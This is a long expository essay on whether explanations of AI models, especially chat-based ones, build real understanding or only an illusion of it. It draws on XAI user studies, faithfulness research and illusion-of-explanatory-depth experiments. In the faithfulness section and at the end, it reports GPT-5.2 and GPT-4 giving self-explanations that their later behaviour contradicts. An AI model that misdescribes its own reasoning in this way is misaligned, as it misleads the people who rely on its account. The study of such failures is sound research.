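# Do conversational explanations produce real understanding of AI models or an illusion of it?

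## What does it mean to understand an AI model, and when is that understanding an illusion?

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. For most of the field's history, an explanation was a chart or short text that accompanied the model's answer. People can now also question a chat assistant about another model's decision, or ask a language model to explain its own answer and then ask about the details. Such a conversation may teach a person how the model works, or it may satisfy them without making them any better at predicting what the model will do next.

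For example, a loan officer might ask a bank's chat assistant why its credit-scoring model rejected an applicant. The assistant replies that the applicant's short credit history counted most heavily against her. The officer finds this clear, asks one follow-up question about her income, and moves on. The next applicant has an equally short history, so the officer expects another rejection, but the model approves him. The assistant's reply was accurate, but it described how the facts combined for the first applicant, who also had high debts. The officer mistook it for a rule about all applicants.

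The officer is invented, but researchers have watched people reason this way. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network on six facts about each credit applicant, reaching 73% accuracy, and interviewed nine people about three standard explanations of the network's decisions. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they needed information it did not contain, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. For instance, one curve showed how an applicant's score would move if a single feature changed, and participants took its shape as evidence of how important that feature was. Further explanations, from a dashboard or a chat assistant, did not reliably correct this misreading. The interviews show how the error arises, but nine are too few to establish how common it is.

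### Three things a person can understand

The loan officer understood the sentence on the screen but not the model. The subject matter, the explanation and the model are three separate things a person can understand.

Understanding an AI model is different from understanding its subject matter or an explanation of it. Understanding the subject matter of lending, for example, means knowing what makes a borrower likely to repay, regardless of what any model computes. Some research on explanatory dialogue tests only people's understanding of the subject matter. For *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), a physicist and the head of a sleep laboratory validated the questionnaires that measured what people had understood after talking with a language model. Understanding an explanation means reading correctly what it shows and seeing what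 it leaves open. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people discussed a fixed explanation of a classification model with a chat agent, and the researchers tested how well they understood that explanation. Understanding the model means knowing how it gets from inputs to outputs well enough to deal with new inputs.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) express the difference between subject and model mathematically. They define *f* as the function that gives the true answer for every input, *g* as the function the model computes, and *z* as the model's error, which is 1 wherever *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) and 0 elsewhere. They reviewed 32 studies with human participants and could classify every behavioural measure of understanding under *f*, *g* or *z*. The most common design showed people a prediction with an explanation and scored their final decision,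 which mainly tests their understanding of *f*. Which function matters depends on who needs the understanding. A loan officer chiefly needs to understand *f*, while a rejected applicant who wants to appeal needs to understand *g* and especially *z*.

Researchers often measure one kind of understanding and report another. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people a loan-approval task, some with a dashboard of explanations and some with a chat assistant. Their abstract says the chat can bring "a better understanding of the AI system", but their results did not support that hypothesis. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chat, and people whose assistant ran on a language model did significantly worse on the only objective measure of understanding. That measure compared the three features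 that participants said had influenced their own decision with the features that weighed most in the model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. Participants did not have to predict what the model would do.

### Kinds of explanation

Four kinds of explanation recur in the experiments. The examples below all concern the refused applicant.

| Kind | What it gives | Example |
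|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How far each feature pushed a prediction up or down | Short credit history: strongly against. Income: slightly in favour. |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input that would have changed the output | With three more years of credit history, the application would have passed. |
| Self-explanation | A language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer | I advised refusal because the history is too short to judge the risk. |
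| Chain of thought | The steps that a language model writes out before its answer | The history is short. The debts are high for this income. So: refuse. |

A separate program computes feature importance and counterfactual explanations by running the model on many inputs. The most common program for feature importance is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. A counterfactual on its own is a changed input, and researchers also use counterfactuals as test questions to see whether a person can predict the model's new output. Self-explanations and chains of thought are text that the language model generates itself. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts the chain of thought as one form of self-explanation. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that researchers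 introduced it mainly to improve model performance, and that a coherent chain may still rationalise an answer after the fact.

Any of these can be static, given once in a fixed form that the reader cannot ask about, or conversational, given over several turns in which the person can ask questions. The assistant that He and colleagues built could answer questions about which features mattered most, what smallest change would flip the decision, and what the model would decide if the applicant's details were changed. Asking that last question is a small experiment on the model. The loan officer could have asked about someone with the same history but lower debts and learned at once that the rule was wrong.

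That is the main reason to expect dialogue to help, and older work supports it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction", because what explains something to a person depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. But the officer saw no reason to ask. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, describe this as a general weakness of dialogue systems, which assume that users know which questions to ask.

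It also matters whether the language model is explaining another model or itself. In the credit experiments, the language model only selects an explanation method, runs it on a separate scoring model and puts the result into words. When a person asks a language model about its own answer, the conversation provides no independent calculation to check the explanation against.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

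An explanation can misrepresent a model even if the reader understands the explanation perfectly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility and faithfulness, the two terms most later authors use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since nothing in the text would alert the judge to the problem.

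In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. If a language model gives different diagnoses for two heart patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should mention age. One of GPT-5.2's explanations clearly failed this test. The model had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would do nothing again.

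An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answers or why it made errors. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs, which makes it more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

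The two failures need different remedies. GPT-5.2's explanation misdescribed the model, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The loan officer concluded more from a true explanation than it supported, and a more faithful explanation would not have prevented that.

### Perceived and measured understanding

An explanation leaves a person with a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that the person uses to predict what it will do. Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, but they can ask people to describe it, draw it or predict the system's behaviour. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) treats prediction as a measure of the mental model's quality. These methods may give different results. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from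 enabledness, or "knowing how", and each can be shallow or deep. For example, a loan officer may know that credit history weighs heavily in a model without knowing how to work out the model's next decision.

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, usually on a rating scale. Hoffman and colleagues built a questionnaire for it with items such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying." Measured understanding is how well people do on a test, such as predicting the model's outputs. Ratings are much easier to collect, and researchers often rely on them. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed human evaluations of explainable systems and found few that looked at mental models directly, and those few used self-reports or interviews. Researchers still rely on ratings, though some now make clear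 that they measure perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues added text by a language model to technical charts and found that the ratings of 128 participants rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They call this perceived understanding throughout, and acknowledge that their design could not measure mental models objectively.

Here, an illusion of understanding means a rise in perceived understanding without a matching rise in measured understanding. It is related to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overrate how well one understands the way something works until one has to explain it. The rise is judged against a test taken beforehand or against a group that received no explanation or a different one. A high self-rating alone does not show an illusion, because the person may be right.

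| | Measured understanding rises | Measured understanding does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived understanding rises** | Genuine understanding, and the person knows it | Illusion |
| **Perceived understanding does not rise** | Unnoticed understanding | No effect |

User studies have found differences between how well people understand a model and how well they think they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of such studies, cites an experiment in which explanations that exposed a model's workings improved people's test results but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood. Counterfactual explanations tend to show the opposite pattern. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people's ratings consistently favour them, but that evidence of an objective gain is mixed. Three earlier studies could not confirm one, while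 others did.

The definition is stricter than common usage. He and colleagues suspect that both their chat and their dashboard created an illusion of explanatory depth, because people with either interface accepted too many wrong answers. An illusion is one possible cause of such overreliance, but their comparison of chat with dashboard showed no rise in perceived understanding, so it does not establish an illusion. The definition also depends on the choice of test, since one that is too short or too easy may miss a real gain and make it look like an illusion.

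### Why predicting failures is the demanding test

Simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's outputs, is an imperfect test of whether they understand the model, because someone who knows nothing about it can still score highly. Suppose a person knows the right answer to each of 100 questions and assumes that the model will give it. If the model is right on 95 of them, the person predicts those 95 outputs correctly and misses all five errors. In the notation above, the person has used *f* as a guess at *g*, which succeeds wherever *z* = 0 and fails wherever *z* = 1. Their score therefore equals the model's accuracy, and the same strategy would score higher on a more accurate model.

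Asking people to predict in advance which tasks a model will get wrong removes this shortcut. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one mark of a successful explanation is that users can predict what the system will do in the cases it gets wrong. A fair test must also count false alarms, since someone who predicts failure on every task will catch every error.

People can know how a model generally behaves without knowing where it errs. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants correctly answered about 48% of questions on how a prediction model behaves, where guessing would give 20%, and about 33% of questions on where it errs, where guessing would give 17%. These scores are roughly 35% of the way from guessing to a perfect score for the model's behaviour, and 19% for its errors. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is only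 suggestive.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. An error is a mismatch between *f* and *g*, so spotting one requires knowledge of both, but existing explanations come from *g* alone. Chen and colleagues prove that once a person has seen the model's prediction for a case, such an explanation cannot improve their judgement of whether the prediction is wrong unless they bring some intuition about the task. They illustrate this with an alien who reads no human language and watches a model sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters to the sports category, but not whether the link is sensible. A human reader can judge that, and will become suspicious when a model relies on an irrelevant word.

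Even with a perfect account of the model, then, the loan officer could spot its mistakes only with some knowledge of lending or a record of where the model has failed before. Chen and colleagues suggest including such records in explanations, for example by stating how accurate the model is when a particular word drives its decision. Their proof also assumes that the model's output is already the best answer it can give. That assumption is reasonable for a credit score but less obviously true of a language model, which may identify a mistake in its own answer when someone asks a second question.

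## Why do people think they understand more than they do?

The loan officer who misread the chat assistant's reply did not sense any gap in their understanding. People also overestimate how well they understand much simpler machines, such as the zippers they use every day. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have a standard procedure for revealing it, which researchers have since adapted to AI explanations.

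### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University devised the procedure in 2002. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. The training, which Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, used a crossbow to show what a person with a shallow, middling or deep understanding could explain. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they next wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these items work, with a causal link from each step to the next.

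Participants rated themselves again after writing. They then got a diagnostic question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer. For example, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), who repeated the procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked how pulling the handle of an air pump causes air to enter the chamber. After another rating, participants read a short expert account and rated themselves twice more, first on how much they had known before reading it and then on how much they understood now.

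Rozenblit and Keil's first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but they found the same pattern in further studies. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman recalls in *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, that people began near the middle of the scale, failed badly at explaining, and then rated themselves lower. Larger recent experiments find a modest fall in ratings. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices and explained one. Their average rating for that device fell from 3.99 to 3.60.

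Rozenblit and Keil also ran the test on other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films and how to cook pasta. People's ratings of their understanding did not fall for procedures, and fell much less for facts and stories than for devices. This is their main reason for treating the illusion as more specific than general overconfidence, which should make people overrate their knowledge of film plots as well.

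### Is the fall in ratings an artefact?

The contrast has held up only in part. The doctoral thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024) did find the illusion for familiar film plots, but again found none for common procedures. When the thesis added procedures to an experimental design that had previously produced the illusion, the illusion disappeared altogether, which the original theory doesn't obviously predict.

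Separate evidence suggests that the illusion differs from general overconfidence. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three preregistered studies with 607 people, which either made participants feel powerful or measured how powerful they already felt. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

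A more awkward possibility is that people lower their ratings simply because they are asked twice. They may think harder the second time, or feel that their first answer was a boast. Most early studies could not rule this out for the design that Meyers and colleagues used, so the team added a control group to two of its three experiments. This group copied out a description of a bedroom between the two ratings, without explaining anything. Everyone rated all six items both times, so the results also show whether ratings changed for items that people had not explained.

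| Experiment | What people did between the ratings | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | Explained this item | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| | Explained a different item | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2: devices | Explained this item | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| | Explained a different item | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| | Copied a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, nature, politics | Explained this item | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
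| | Explained a different item | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| | Copied a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Rating twice produced about half of the fall in Experiment 2 by itself. The additional fall for the explained item only just reached significance on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.046), and in Experiment 3 it was 0.06 points. More people also seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to write an explanation, which could bias the comparison. Without a control group, a fall of 0.2 points after an explanation is therefore very weak evidence that explaining caused it.

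People also became less sure that they understood items they had not explained. This is harder to square with the usual account, that people lower their rating because they have found a particular gap in their knowledge, since failing to explain a zipper reveals no gap in what they know about helicopters or snow. Wilson found the same with a different design, in which people explained six devices and rated twelve. Wilson also objects that Meyers and colleagues collected all the second ratings on one page, which invites people to compare the item they had explained with the others.

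In the 2024 thesis, Meyers proposes that explaining an item exposes gaps in what people know about it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while. In support, Meyers used ChatGPT to grade the written explanations. For explained items, the fall in a person's rating was related to how far their first rating had exceeded the quality of their explanation. There was no such relation for the other items. This suggests that part of the fall came from people discovering gaps in their knowledge of the item they explained, although the raw numbers do not separate this from the general loss of confidence.

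Another statistical objection is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people give them again. It probably matters less here because regression raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so by itself it should leave a group's average roughly unchanged. Wilson also repeated the procedure a week later and found that explaining lowered ratings a second time, which we would not expect from regression.

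People rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it, and ambiguous wording in the first question seems to account for some of that drop but not all of it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people first rate how well they know what a device does, and rate how well they know its mechanism only after trying to explain it. They gave 83 students either the original instructions or a version that asked specifically about a device's physical and mechanical workings. With the specific version, ratings fell considerably less, and for the air pump they did not fall at all. But in their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues told participants from the start to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next, and ratings still fell.

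Surveys can avoid the problem of repeated ratings by comparing what people claim with what they can do. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* asked people in several countries whether they could explain a concept, then had them pick the accepted definition and explanation from three options each. Over 70% said they could explain climate change, but only 41% picked correctly. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, where over 70% claimed to know and at least 63% picked correctly.

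Wilson lists replications of the basic finding for devices, government policies, historical and economic issues, and mental disorders. It is still unclear how much of the fall in ratings comes from the explanation itself, and whether people who lower their ratings have found out what they don't know or only feel humbler.

### Where the confidence comes from

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes suggested by Rozenblit and Keil, then applies them to AI. One is that people mistake labels for mechanisms. Most devices consist of parts that have parts of their own, and someone who can name the slider and teeth of a zipper may think they know how these lock together. People make this mistake more easily when the parts are visible, because they can work out much of a mechanism while looking at it. Another cause is that people overrate their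 memory. They expect to recall later what they could see at the time, but their mental image lacks the detail.

The other two causes concern feedback. People can tell whether they know a capital city because the question has one answer, but an explanation has no obvious end point, since one can always ask how the next part works. They therefore have no clear standard for judging whether they understand something. They also get little practice at explaining. Most people recall facts and tell stories every day but seldom explain how something works, so they seldom find out that they can't.

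These last two causes fit the finding about procedures particularly well. Anyone who has cooked pasta knows when the task is finished and has probably had to do it without help. But ordinary devices such as zippers and can openers have hidden parts, many layers and no clear end point, so experiments with them do little to separate the causes. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's result supports the explanation that people confuse what a thing does with how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* traces this confusion partly to ordinary language. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A user who says they understand how a chatbot works may likewise mean that they know how to get a useful answer from it.

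AI explanations can lead people to make the same mistakes. Chromik and colleagues point out that people can mistake a feature-importance chart for the model's mechanism, although the chart hides interactions between features, which may matter much more for one applicant than for another. People may also infer a rule from a few cases and remember it better than the cases that contradict it.

### Knowledge that is within reach

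Another explanation is the community-of-knowledge account, which Sloman has helped to develop. It holds that people don't distinguish well between what they know and what others know. Wilson gives the example that almost everyone "knows" humans need oxygen to live, but only a small fraction can say why. Relying on other people's knowledge is sensible and usually harmless, but it means that people can feel they know something when they know very little about it themselves.

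Wilson describes an experiment in which Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up phenomena, which no one could have understood. People rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easily accessible.

Searching the internet also makes people think they understand more than they do. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on people who had looked up explanations online. The searchers then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who had not searched. Their higher ratings could not reflect anything they had learned, since they had not looked up those topics. The researchers concluded that people had mistaken access to information for their own knowledge.

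A chatbot is even easier to consult than a search engine, and it gives a finished explanation where a search engine mostly gives documents. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as access becomes easier and more seamless, and adds that people may think an authoritative source has explained something more deeply than it has. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the search experiments, but it could be wrong because a chatbot can tell users what is missing, unlike a search engine, which leaves them to judge that themselves. A chatbot can also ask them questions.

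Reading or watching an explanation can also make people overestimate their understanding, apart from the sense that more knowledge is available. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that viewers who can follow what happens in a video assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. A clear chatbot reply might mislead readers in the same way, because following each sentence is much easier than producing the explanation unaided.

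### What happens when people learn from a chatbot

Students do learn with chatbots. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a gain of 0.87 standard deviations in immediate academic performance, a large effect, and 0.46 in critical thinking. It also cites a study that found lower brain engagement among people who used a language model for a task, and another that linked higher confidence in AI to less critical thinking. But confidence in an AI is different from confidence in one's own understanding, and people may make less effort without misjudging how much they learned. To find an illusion, researchers have to compare what learners think they learned with what they actually learned.

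Eleftheriou and colleagues tested four chatbots in an experiment from April 2026 with 85 participants at European universities. Each participant used one chatbot for two tasks. In one, they questioned it about an academic concept until they could show that they understood the concept well enough. In the other, they solved a logic puzzle with its help. One chatbot was a standard assistant. The researchers designed the other three to make students think more, after interviewing 16 students about how they used AI and what would keep them engaged.

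One of these designs used what the researchers call future-self explanations. In the interviews, students had said they wanted something like a conversation with a version of themselves who knew more. A second used contrasts, because students had said that a wrong answer or an alternative approach would make them stop and think. The third gave guided hints.

People who used the standard chatbot reported high understanding but learned the least. Those given guided hints learned the most, without a proportional increase in frustration. Future-self explanations took more mental effort, but brought people's view of their own understanding closest to their actual understanding. For someone deciding whether to trust their own judgement of an AI model, an accurate view of their understanding may matter as much as how much they learn, since people who know that they don't understand a model can at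 least check its answers.

The result for the standard chatbot fits the definition of an illusion used here, because its users learned less than the other groups but still rated their understanding highly. The ranking of the other designs is less certain. The 85 participants were split into four groups of about 21, so a few unusual students could change the order. All four groups used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same students would have judged their understanding more accurately after reading a textbook page. The students were also learning about a subject or solving a puzzle, and none of them had to predict what the chatbot would do.

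A less helpful chatbot might teach more if it gives hints instead of complete answers, because learners then have something to work out for themselves. Eleftheriou and colleagues point to older research in which students who explained material to themselves did better on tests, because explaining helped them notice gaps and connect ideas. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure uses self-explanation to expose overconfidence. Adding questions is not enough, however. Eleftheriou and colleagues also cite evidence that a chatbot's questions can make people more engaged without making them learn more.

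### Applying the procedure to AI explanations

Chromik and colleagues applied the procedure used with zippers to a machine-learning model. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from seven facts about each borrower who would default on a loan. Its predictions were right for 83% of borrowers outside its training data. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and SHAP calculated the strength of each effect. Participants could also load new sets of requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

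Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. The crowd workers first spent five minutes with only the predictions. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, took a prediction test and saw their results. After every stage, they rated their understanding on the seven-point scale, which the researchers had adapted to the model. A rating of 1 meant knowing which facts the model had and what it predicted, 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant knowing how much each value counted and how the values might interact.

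| Average rating after | Moderated (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Before they saw any explanation, the crowd workers already rated their understanding above 4, which meant they claimed to know roughly how important each feature was. After the explanations, their ratings rose to 4.75. But nobody took a prediction test before seeing the explanations, and no comparison group spent the extra minutes on predictions alone. The rise in ratings may therefore have come with a real gain in understanding, or it may have come from more time with the table.

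The test asked people to place six borrowers in one of five risk bands, and twice to pick the riskiest or safest of three. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but they closed only about 16% and 13% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Scoring by exact bands makes these results look a little worse than they were, because a prediction of 25% counted as wrong for a borrower whose risk was 11%. On average, people missed by about one band.

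After writing, ratings in the moderated group fell by 0.65 points, more than three times the fall that Meyers and colleagues found when people copied a text, so a second rating alone is unlikely to have caused it. Among the crowd workers, ratings fell by 0.14 points, which was not significant and is about what rating twice would produce. The drop that defines the illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's work therefore appeared only in the smaller group. Chromik and colleagues think the crowd workers put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their understanding. The crowd workers did spend less time on the explanations, 3.8 minutes against 9.8 in the moderated group. But the two groups also differed in age, education and recruitment, so effort is a plausible explanation that the study did not isolate.

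The crowd workers' confidence fell only when they saw their results, dropping by almost a full point on average, to below where it had been before any explanation. This shows that they had expected to do better, but it is weaker evidence for an illusion of explanatory depth in particular. Anyone who learns that they got fewer than three out of eight answers right has a good reason to lower their rating, even if the quiz was about capital cities. Chromik and colleagues had no such quiz for comparison.

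Testing people's predictions of the model did not lower their confidence that they understood it. After making eight predictions, most of them wrong, the crowd workers rated their understanding as highly as before, and the moderated group rated theirs slightly higher than before. Making a prediction apparently did not alert people to their errors the way writing did for the moderated group, and they needed to see what the model had actually predicted.

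The chance to experiment didn't protect participants either. They couldn't ask questions in words, but they could change an invented borrower's details and see how the prediction changed, which the loan officer never tried. Six people in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked, and they often experimented this way. All six realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged by how much. One participant decided early on that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, and gave up this rule only after loading several new sets of borrowers and finding a borrower who contradicted it.

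## How can understanding of a model be measured?

In the lending experiment, a prediction test showed how little the crowd workers understood, which their ratings alone would not have done. Most objective measures of understanding are tests like this one, in which people predict what a model will do. These tests are better evidence than ratings, but their results depend heavily on how researchers design them.

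### Why ratings are not enough

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's preferences, their predictions of an AI's decisions and their performance on a real task. The AI was simulated, and judged from a photograph whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. It judged 75% of the plates correctly. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates whose fat content was known. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

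In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of 24 plates and predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for real use. In the second experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
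| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they judged the food themselves, most preferred the lists of ingredients, although they accepted the AI's wrong recommendations more often with those lists. They rated their understanding about equally with both kinds of explanation. Their scores on the prediction task did not indicate that either kind would help them more. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind, but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

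Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People predicting an AI must study its explanations, whereas people judging food can ignore them and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. This fits the theory, but the group was small and mostly graduate students.

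The proxy task also had a weakness: participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right. They averaged 64%. The experiment therefore shows that this particular prediction test was a poor guide to real decisions, and a better one might have been more informative.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the two basic forms of prediction test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, a loan officer might have to name a change that would get a rejected applicant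 accepted.

Later researchers mostly make the change themselves and ask people to predict the new output. The officer would say whether the model would accept the same applicant with half the debt. This version is easier to run with many people because every participant answers the same question and nobody has to invent a change.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count both forms as simplified tests, which are cheaper than studying professionals at work and don't need experts. They list simplifying a task without losing what matters about it as an open problem. The food experiments show that a simplified test can easily lose something important, in this case the freedom to ignore the explanation.

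People can often predict a model's output without any explanation, so a high score alone does not show that an explanation helped. The usual solution is to measure the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If people predict 60% of a model's outputs correctly without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest possible gain, since someone who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

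### A controlled test of five explanation methods

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the first tests that isolated the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a model's output. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

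The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, without seeing any explanations or looking back at the examples.

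In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the correct answer and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. Afterwards, they repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

Each control removes a way to score well without learning anything from the explanations. Explained examples never appear in the forward test, because some explanations give away the answer. The first round of predictions shows how much people learn from examples alone. The model is right on half of the test examples, so a person who always gives the true answer scores only 50%. Half of the edits in the counterfactual test leave the model's prediction unchanged, so repeating the original output every time doesn't help. Participants must answer every question, because letting them skip some would make a method whose explanations cover only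 a few inputs look better than it is.

No group studied the examples a second time without explanations, so some of any gain could come from practice. But practice would normally make explanations look more useful than they are, so it can't explain why so few of them helped.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum and shows the features with the largest weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. A prototype explanation shows the most similar case the model has learned, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that would flip the prediction. The composite explanation combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with significant changes in bold. It counts each prediction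 twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were significant, and we would expect about one by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The experiment was also small, with 39 completed tests and margins of error mostly between 8 and 13 points, so it may have missed useful effects from some of the other methods.

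Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. These ratings did not detectably predict whether participants answered the counterfactual question correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy.

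One film review shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for this. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other changes were made, the model classified the review as negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict how the model would classify the edited version. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

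### Precision and generality

Explanations in ordinary language often have implications far beyond the answer they explain. For instance, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

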